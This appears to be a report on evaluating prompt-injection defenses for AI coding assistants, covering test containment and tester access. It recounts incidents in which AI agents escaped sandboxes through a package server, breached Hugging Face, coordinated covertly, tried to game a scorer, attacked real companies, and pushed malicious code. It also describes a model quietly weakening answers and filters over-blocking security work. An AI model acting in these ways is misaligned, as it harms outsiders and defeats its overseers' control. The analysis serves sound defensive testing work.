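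The problem may be smaller than the 17 categories suggest, since eight of them contain only one paper. Rashidi also left out defenses that work only on the text a model reads, and researchers in that field do share tests. Das and colleagues tried their defense on five existing benchmarks, and Chang and colleagues compared NameTrap with the closest earlier attack. But sharing a benchmark helps only if it is a good one, and many of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked nearly perfect on existing tests.

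### Would vendors just game a standard?

The lack of a standard may do no harm. If one existed, vendors would train for it, buyers would mistake a high score for safety, and attackers would use attacks the test didn't include. Results from AgentDojo give some support to this view. CAISI's new attacks on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked far more often than the benchmark's existing ones, so a company that had relied on the existing attacks would have badly underestimated the risk. Penetration testing also has no common score, and it still finds flaws that people can fix.

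This is a strong argument against using a fixed benchmark to certify safety, but a weaker one against having a benchmark at all, because a failed test is still informative even if vendors have trained for it. In 2025, plain requests under a suspicious heading got Cursor and Copilot to run attackers' commands in 41–84% of tests. A product that failed the same test today, after its vendor had more than a year to study it, would be unsafe to use without approval prompts.

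Without a standard, vendors can also make their products look safer than they are by choosing the attacks, the number of attempts and the unit for reporting results. Outsiders will find this harder to detect than training on a public test. The lack of a standard mainly hurts buyers, who can't compare products, and smaller vendors whose good results nobody has a reason to believe. It hurts people looking for individual flaws much less, because they can report an attack on one product without knowing how any other product would have done.

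## What makes a test environment safe

A test that repeats hundreds of attacks on every new release must run where a successful attack harms nobody. Penetration testing relies partly on the tester's judgement for this, since a person who accidentally gets into a stranger's payroll database will normally stop. A model under test may issue thousands of commands that nobody has read, so the test environment needs containment, which means keeping the effects of those commands away from everyone who hasn't agreed to the test.

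In 2026, containment failed at OpenAI and at a testing firm that worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had to stop a test after models began targeting outsiders. In all these tests the model's job was to attack something, so the tests are an imperfect guide to testing a coding assistant that is being attacked.

### Four requirements

No official standard defines containment for such tests. The nearest equivalent is a set of practices in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow. Most of these practices fall under four requirements.

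The environment should have no network path that the testers did not intend. Anthropic's default is a sandbox with no internet access, connected only to the service that runs the model. Testers should confirm this isolation before each evaluation. They also need to check for indirect routes, because a sandbox that cannot reach the internet directly may still be able to reach a server that can.

The test environment should also contain no real credentials or targets. The key that gives access to the model should stay outside the sandbox, and any passwords left inside as bait should not give access to anything of value. Fictional companies should have names that no real company uses.

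Testers should monitor the run live and be able to stop it, because reading the logs a week later helps them find the victims but is too late to protect them. Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Finally, the test needs a stated scope, like the rules of engagement for a penetration test. Anthropic wants every prompt to list the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits, and to phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." That instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false, and a model that believes it may conclude that the websites it can see are fake.

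A written scope is the weakest barrier of the four because it works only if the model complies. AISI's *Incident Report* likewise says that containment in general should not depend on a model choosing to respect its boundaries.

### The assistant as victim and the model as attacker

Testers of indirect prompt injection usually write the payload themselves, so they know roughly what will happen if it works. Zhu and colleagues had the stolen file sent to a mock server, and Nakibly and Babo gave the models imitation tools that executed nothing.

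Testers often measure a model's hacking skill with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They usually switch off the safeguards that would make a released model refuse, because they want to know the most it can do. As the model searches for weaknesses, it may find some in the test environment itself. Nobody can list its actions beforehand, because the exercise tests its ability to find unexpected routes.

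### A barrier that broke

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test of this kind using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit flaws in software. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but OpenAI connected them to Artifactory, an internally hosted package server that could reach the internet, so that models could install software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used this server to get out of the sandboxes.

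Starting on 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the public internet. They then looked for solutions to their tasks on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

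METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned shared channel. The agents had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours and spent the following days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. OpenAI found that this effort was pointless because its scoring program checked only for the right answer, which most of the agents already had. Breaking into Hugging Face therefore did not improve their scores.

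A leaky environment also makes the test results invalid. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models could exploit particular flaws, and an answer copied from elsewhere doesn't show whether they can.

The choice of tasks made the problem worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their shared channel. Under Anthropic's practices, testers are now asked to confirm that every task has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look outside the permitted area.

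Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also had warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the shared channel and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that somebody had taken over Artifactory with administrator rights. They rebuilt the server and the tests resumed on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

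The monitoring technology had therefore detected trouble at least twice, but the process for turning an alarm into a decision failed. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. It also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it makes this claim with hindsight, having improved the system after studying this incident.

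OpenAI connected its investigation to the breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach, and disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI has since shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights.

### A barrier that was never there

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing firm that built the environments, Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet connection when the connection was in fact open, so the models did not have to escape the environments to reach the internet.

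In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Four runs reached its systems, including a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped after concluding that the company was real. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

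The count of incidents later rose to four because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. One was from a January 2026 run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff and transcripts.

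Other customers of Irregular made similar announcements. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said Irregular had notified it on 29 July of an incident involving its models. Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into the systems of three companies during an Irregular test in May. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running record of these cases, Google had known since July. It had not thought the hacks worth announcing, because Gemini did no harm and stopped each time it determined that the company was real.

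Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August before Google's confirmation, traces the disclosed incidents to one underlying problem. Irregular's staff had checked the fictional company's name but missed a little-known real domain. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It attributes them to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. An open connection affecting several scenarios would explain Anthropic's cases better than one overlooked domain name.

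The announcements by Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI about Irregular show how far one contractor's mistake can spread when most leading laboratories use the same contractor, so they should not count as four independent failures.

AISI's case differed because it had left internet access open on purpose. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving the network and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

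| Test | When | Why models could reach outsiders | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | July 2026 | Unknown flaw in a shared package server | Breach of Hugging Face, code run on 41 servers |
| Anthropic's, run with Irregular | January to July 2026 | Connection left open by mistake | Four incidents, with credentials and live data taken |
| Meta's, run by Irregular | Disclosed August 2026 | Connection left open by mistake | One company hacked |
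| Google's, run by Irregular | May 2026 | Not stated in Google's confirmation | Three companies hacked |
| AISI's own | July 2026 | Connection open on purpose | 19 unsanctioned actions, no known harm |

### What each failure means for design

Before the run, a tester can check for an open internet connection by trying to load an outside website from inside the sandbox. One attempt shows whether the direct route is closed. Waiting for a model to reveal an open connection is far less reliable. If an incident occurs in one run out of 10,000, a rehearsal of 100 runs has only a 1% chance of producing one.

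This check would not have helped OpenAI, whose sandboxes had no direct connection. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the breach, it described the environment as "highly isolated", which was fair by the usual standards. The flaw was in another company's software, and nobody had known about it. Designers cannot remove flaws that nobody has found, but they can build the environment so that a single flaw is not enough to cause a breach. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from these sandboxes and added independent network controls, so an agent that takes over one service should still face another barrier.

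Security monitoring also needs to be out of the agents' reach. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's network read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. A monitoring tool that shares a password store with the systems it monitors could fail along with them.

Anthropic recommends a more demanding rehearsal, in which the model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This could reveal an unknown flaw of the kind that OpenAI's agents found, but a rehearsal that ends without an escape doesn't prove that the sandbox is secure. OpenAI's agents had many attempts and could build on each other's discoveries.

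In July Anthropic said that its own incidents, unlike OpenAI's, were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) similarly distinguishes configuration errors from the flaw exploited in OpenAI's case. This distinction helps in deciding what to repair but offers less reassurance about the models. Anthropic later revised its account of why Claude had acted as it did.

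### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own restricted view of files and network connections, but the program still shares the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw in that kernel may let the program escape into the host. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so a program that exploits a flaw in that kernel would normally also have to defeat the software that imitates the computer to reach the host. Containers start faster and use less memory than virtual machines, which makes them attractive for a benchmark with thousands of runs.

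The OpenAI incident shows the risk of a shared kernel. On 19 July, agents used a recently published Linux flaw to escape a container running Artifactory, take control of the host machine, and move from there to connected systems. OpenAI now requires high-risk code from models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Anthropic has moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation and has its unreleased models try to break out of it.

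But a stronger sandbox would not have kept the agents off the internet. On 9 July an agent had already gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. When it tried to reach the internet from there, OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. It got out only by going through Artifactory, the one exception to those controls.

AISI used virtual machines in its July test. No agent escaped from one, but none tried to, since the internet was already open to them, so the incident is little evidence of how strong the machines were. AISI's sandboxing guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to the design of the test, which seems right. A test that plants a harmless command in a file may need only a container, while one that instructs a model to find new exploits calls for a virtual machine with tightly limited services around it.

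Simple configuration mistakes may also be more common than sandbox escapes. Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox software. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

### Realism against isolation

Sealing the environment off from the internet can make a test less realistic. Real attackers go online to look up flaws, download tools and find exposed passwords, so a model that does badly without internet access might do much better when a criminal uses it. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. AISI had opened its connection for the same reason and considered the risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models. It now says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough, and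 it will require a justification each time a test needs the internet.

A filtered connection, the obvious compromise, can fail too. OpenAI gave some of its training tasks web access through a service with central controls. In May, agents used that service and passwords they had found online to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay for further requests. The filter restricted where the agents could connect, but a permitted website may have functions that nobody considered when approving it.

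A realistic scene can also confuse the model about what is real. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude was told in its prompts that the environment was a simulation without internet access. When Claude reached real systems, it often treated them as part of the exercise. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the malicious package would be wrong on the real internet, and then argued that the internet was simulated. Its evidence included the computers' clocks, which gave the year as 2026.

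Anthropic first said that the models had acted on a false but arguably reasonable belief, but withdrew this explanation in a later assessment. Researchers edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and reran it from points in the transcript. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the company was in scope. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

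These experiments give some support to stating the scope in the prompt, but they also count against relying on it, because Mythos 5 continued despite considerable evidence that it should stop. The internal research model that did stop may have done so by chance, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

Anthropic then built a safe imitation of the Mythos 5 incident to test newer models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the newer models first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might take such actions less often against a real company. But the 30% figure could also be accurate, because Mythos 5 said the same thing in the July incident, when the environment was real. Researchers cannot easily tell which is true from a sealed test, and an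 open test would put a real company at risk.

Even choosing a domain name for the fictional target involves this trade-off. Internet standards reserve certain endings, such as `.test`, so that they never lead to a public website. An address with one of these endings could not match a real domain, but it would also reveal to the model that the company is invented.

A test environment can be badly set up without endangering anyone. Suppose a setup error gives a model more access to a simulated company network than the testers intended, and the model then takes over the network. Nobody outside is harmed, but the test is flawed because its result may overstate what the model could have done from the planned starting point. Testers should check for both safety and validity, since passing one check is no evidence of passing the other.

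### What carries over to coding assistants

Most tests of prompt injection can be realistic without putting outsiders at risk. The assistant needs a real project, real tools and a password where it would normally find one, but the password doesn't have to give access to anything valuable. Testers could use a token that works only in a temporary project they own. It would be nearly worthless if it leaked, and it would avoid the problem in some of the simulations Isbarov and colleagues examined, where an empty token file made the results misleading.

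Monitoring should also be easier. Irregular says that a hacking test produces so much suspicious activity that a real incident is hard to spot. A coding assistant fixing a bug has little reason to contact unknown servers, so any connection other than to the model, the package server or the testers' mock server should trigger an alarm. The alarm should respond to the connection itself, not to the model's account of it. Anthropic found that its monitors of written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, they classified the environment as simulated.

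The network requirement applies to coding assistants almost unchanged. They constantly install packages, so their test environment will probably include a package server much like OpenAI's. A model may also probe that server without being told to attack. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, the package server. A coding assistant with a missing dependency is in a similar position, since it also lacks something it needs to finish its task.

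The model was still in training and lacked the protections of a finished product. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the released Codex's instructions and harness cut the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of its former level. Testing the complete product is therefore less risky than testing the bare model. Researchers who turn off approvals and safeguards to see what the model does by itself lose some of that protection and should use a stricter test environment to compensate.

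Stating the scope is harder when the assistant is the target of the attack. A prompt that lists forbidden servers could make the model respond more cautiously and lower the attack success rate, so the test would no longer measure how the product behaves for an ordinary user. Testers can keep the scope in their own notes and enforce it through network restrictions, leaving the user's request as it would be in normal use.

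A safe test environment must also contain its payloads. One of AISI's agents hid instructions in public places where it expected other coding agents to read them, which turned a hacking test into a prompt injection attack on strangers. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison, points out that OpenAI's agents had changed each other's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared package cache, although each ran in its own sandbox. He thinks this has the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads from one victim to the next. A tester who puts a payload in a public project takes a similar but smaller risk, because other people's assistants might read it.

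Adaptive tests need the most care because they often include an attacking model as well as the assistant under attack. Kurakin and colleagues used 16 cooperating agents, and nobody can approve every payload from such a group in advance. The agents have also been told to find a way in. They should run under the rules for a hacking test, in an environment separate from the assistant's, and the two environments should be able to exchange only the payload and the result.

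## What outside testers are given access to

The owner of an online shop can give penetration testers a copy of the whole website. Testers of Claude Code or Codex can install the harness on their own machines, but the model runs on the developer's servers, so Anthropic or OpenAI decides who may use the model, which safeguards stay on, and how much testers learn about what happened during a run.

Outside evaluators of frontier models often get limited access, information and time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

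### Five levels of access

Suppose a tester plants a file with instructions for Claude Code to send a dummy password to a mock server. After 200 runs, the server has never received the password.

A tester who has only the finished product can conclude that a user with the same version, settings and request would probably have kept the password, which is what a customer most wants to know. The transcript also shows whether the assistant tried to run a command. If it never tried, though, the tester can't tell whether the model ignored the file on its own or because a filter had warned it.

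Developers also offer their models through an API, an interface that lets other software send text to the model directly. Testers can then put the model in their own harness, move the payload around and compare several models under the same conditions. This shows how readily the model follows planted text, but not whether Claude Code would have stopped the resulting command. Fu and colleagues found that their attacks worked far more often in a plain research harness than in Codex or Claude Code. The developer's filters may also still be running behind the API.

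With the safeguards off, testers can measure how much of the protection came from the filters and how much from the model. They can also find out how much harm the model could do if someone got past its safeguards, but they learn little about how well an ordinary user is protected. Testers who get such access before a release may have a slightly different model from the one customers receive. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, assessed GPT-5.3-Codex using a "near-final" version that it considered representative.

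Internal logs and configuration could explain the 200 failures by showing which filter reacted, what the model wrote in its unedited reasoning and which exact versions were running. The company's records are also the best place to look for similar attacks on real customers, although they can't reveal a weakness that nobody has tried to exploit.

A tester can't properly check a fix without access to the final configuration. Britain's AISI took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one that unlocks many kinds of forbidden help. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify the final configuration. A penetration tester in the same position would report a flaw and then have to take the client's word that it was fixed.

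The last level of access is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who has them can run the model on their own computers, keep it from changing and repeat an attack as often as their hardware allows. They can also read the model's internal activity, as Ye and colleagues did to study how models confuse a user's text with a tool's output. But the weights don't include the harness, the filters or the company's monitoring, so a researcher with complete access to the model could know less about whether Claude Code protects a password than a customer who has tried it.

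### When a safeguard replaces the model

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when classifiers detect offensive security techniques, such as building exploits, in a conversation with Claude Fable 5, they pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the older model until they switch back. This also happens in Claude Code. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, so a planted payload could cause the switch even if the user had only asked for a bug fix.

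The older model may be easier to attack. Digital Applied's figures for adaptive attacks on coding were 0.41% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. If half of a tester's runs switched models before the attack took effect, and both figures were rates per run, the test would give

½ × 0.41% + ½ × 2.09% = 1.25%

That is three times the rate for the model the tester meant to measure. An attacker might add security jargon to a file to move the victim onto the weaker model. Testers could check for this by running the same payload with and without the jargon and recording which model answered each time.

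Automated tests through the API can also mistake a blocked request for an attack that the model resisted. The switch is off by default in the API, and a blocked request returns the same status code as a successful one, with a note of why the model stopped. A script that checks only whether the password arrived would miss that note.

Fortune (2026) reported that, at launch, Fable 5 also deliberately weakened its answers to some questions about AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and by October its help page listed such requests among those that trigger a visible switch to another model. Few prompt injection tests would have included these requests. Still, hidden weakening is the worst kind of safeguard for a tester, who can't tell which runs to exclude.

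The obvious remedy is to test with the safeguards off, but they are part of the defense. If a classifier stops the payload on a customer's machine, the customer keeps the password, and a test that left the classifier out would exaggerate the danger. For a simple filter that either blocks a payload or lets it through, the two parts combine like this:

attack success rate = share of payloads that pass the filter × share of those that the model obeys

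Suppose one product's filter stops 95% of payloads and its model follows 40% of the rest, while another product has no filter and a model that follows 2%. Both have an attack success rate of 2%, but an attacker who finds a wording that gets past the first product's filter then succeeds 40% of the time. A buyer would want to know that, but a tester with access only to the finished product may never find such a wording.

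Safeguards can also change while the model's name stays the same. In June, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US said that Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, but that in their own tests legitimate security prompts triggered the switch to Opus 4.8 considerably more often, and that even mentioning CVEs often did so. Security testers are therefore the users most likely to end up testing Opus 4.8 by accident.

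### The restrictions of 2026

Governments also began to decide who could use the newest models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review in which federal agencies could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. A classified threshold determines which models the review covers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense and security think tank RUSI.

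A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

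The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a general rule of recalling products over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. It later said that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

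On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers at the government's request. OpenAI said it had shared the participants' names with the government and didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. AsiaOne reported that the administration had to approve the customers. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had not expected restrictions this severe. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that the approved customers could use the model in Codex. For a time, then, only they could test Codex with OpenAI's best model.

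The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with its new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Users had been without the model for nearly three weeks. In ordinary software, a finding like Amazon's would lead to a patch while customers kept using the product. If a report can cause all users to lose access to a product, outside researchers and vendors both have a reason to keep findings quiet.

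The restrictions extended to a government tester in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) describes the request in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, based on reports by Politico and Bloomberg. An official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The companies had launched all three publicly on 22 September, so AISI could presumably have used them as any customer does, but it stood to lose the deeper access that developers give it.

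The White House reversed this decision in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that AISI had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The June directive and the approved-customer list are therefore no longer in force, and OpenAI has since added newer models to Codex. Most of the remaining limits come from the developers. Fable 5 and 5.1 still redirect offensive-security requests to Opus 4.8, and in September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and promised to expand access. The government has also kept some influence. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that a letter from the Commerce Secretary records Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on future releases. RUSI points out that although the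 pre-release review may be voluntary, the June directive showed that the government can also require what companies have offered to do.

### Trusted-access programmes

Both companies relax their safeguards for some security professionals. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos 5 for defensive work. Others with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply to its Cyber Verification Program, but according to Anthropic's help page, the program covers only the Opus models. Anthropic has promised to consider ways to open up access to Fable 5 for cyberdefense. Verified testers can therefore get fewer refusals from the older Opus models, but not yet from Fable 5, which many Claude Code users are running.

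Anthropic also set up a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks that make Fable 5 give forbidden hacking help. In these attacks, the user is trying to get past the safeguards, rather than a stranger trying to attack the user.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, had three tiers when Claw Times described it in May. Ordinary users had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders had more precise safeguards that allowed work such as analysing malware and checking patches. In the top tier, people who protect critical infrastructure had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model that would help with penetration tests and controlled exploits. OpenAI has released several newer models since, so the tiers may have changed.

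These programmes mainly help people who use the model to test other software. Someone testing Codex itself needs to know which filter stopped an attack, and a more permissive model doesn't reveal that. A more permissive model does help in an adaptive test, where a second model writes the payloads. Kurakin and colleagues found that stronger attacking models succeeded much more often, so an attacking model that refuses much of its task will make the target look safer than it is.

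RUSI reports complaints from security researchers who have trusted access but don't understand what type it is or how much freedom it gives them in testing a model.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A few outside organisations get far more access than any customer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company let METR test its most capable internal models, read their unedited reasoning and see non-public information about how the company used and monitored them. The companies approved which non-public details METR could publish.

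In October Anthropic went further and gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). With such access, evaluators can follow a lead into records that nobody thought to include in the agreement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't see by sending prompts.

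On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments* with four organisations. The terms below come from the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Some of the terms |
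|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks, no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training, by analysing the model's internal activity | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

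Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can request more access as they work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI can also remove confidential information from the report, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete version. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain how the limits affected its conclusions, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". In its general principles for outside assessors, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication, Constantin reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

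Many safety researchers immediately criticised the programme, telling NPR that it fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms didn't meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

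OpenAI disputes this. Mark Chen, its head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

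OpenAI's announcement partly supports both sides. It described a first stage with "selected" models and records, so a narrow start doesn't by itself break the agreement. But it also listed four claims for Apollo to assess, including that models had not attempted subversion during internal use. Evidence from one part of one model's training is hardly enough to assess that claim, and Apollo would need much wider access before its four months are over. Penetration testers also accept a scope set by the owner, but both parties sign it before the test begins.

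None of these assessments tests whether a stranger's file can steer Codex. The same kind of access would be very useful for such a test, because the tester with 200 failed attacks lacked monitoring records and unedited reasoning.

### The case for restriction and the defenders' reply

Anyone who can test a model with its safeguards off can also use it to attack. The model will find the same flaw for a thief as for a penetration tester, and the developer can't tell from the request which of them sent it. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If that is right, each new account without safeguards could give an attacker the abilities of a highly skilled hacker.

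Vetting helps, but the risk grows with the number of people who pass it. If each of 200 approved testers had an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of their account, the chance that at least one did in a given year would be 87%. A developer can close a stolen account but can't recall stolen weights. Logs and filter settings are also sensitive, because an attacker could use them to learn what the filters miss. The containment failures of 2026 showed that good intentions aren't enough. Delaying access at least gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tools.

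Defenders reply that the restrictions often stop them but not attackers. A criminal can use a stolen account or an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download, while a defender who obeys the rules must accept a refusal. For example, when Hugging Face was dealing with the July breach, US models refused to help, so it turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The refusals are understandable, because a filter can't easily tell whether an attacker's commands were entered by the attacker or pasted in by the victim. An open-weight model can also run on the victim's own servers, so the victim doesn't have to send logs full of stolen passwords to another company.

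The reply is convincing for abilities that are already widely available. In Anthropic's own tests after the June directive, Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, reproduced everything in Amazon's report. The reply is much weaker for abilities that Mythos 5 has and no open model does, because refusing to help then keeps something from the attacker. It also supports giving verified defenders quick access in an emergency more than it supports removing safeguards for everyone.

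The conflict is smaller for tests of prompt injection. The tester with the planted file can use the ordinary product rather than a model that will write exploits. They also need a record of which model answered and which filter reacted, and to be told when the model or filter changes. Some of this information could help an attacker tune a payload, but it is far less dangerous than access to Mythos 5 without safeguards, and developers could give it to vetted testers after the run.

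### Do results on open-weight models carry over?

Open-weight models avoid many of these difficulties. Nobody can withdraw or silently change a copy that a tester has downloaded, even during a six-month study. Secret payloads also never have to leave the tester's computers.

Harness flaws found with one model should carry over well to another. Testers can run Codex or Claude Code with an open model, as Chang and colleagues did with Qwen. If the harness lets a command escape its sandbox in such a test, the faulty code is still there when the customer uses Fable 5. Pwn2Own's October rule about model-agnostic prompts relies on the same idea.

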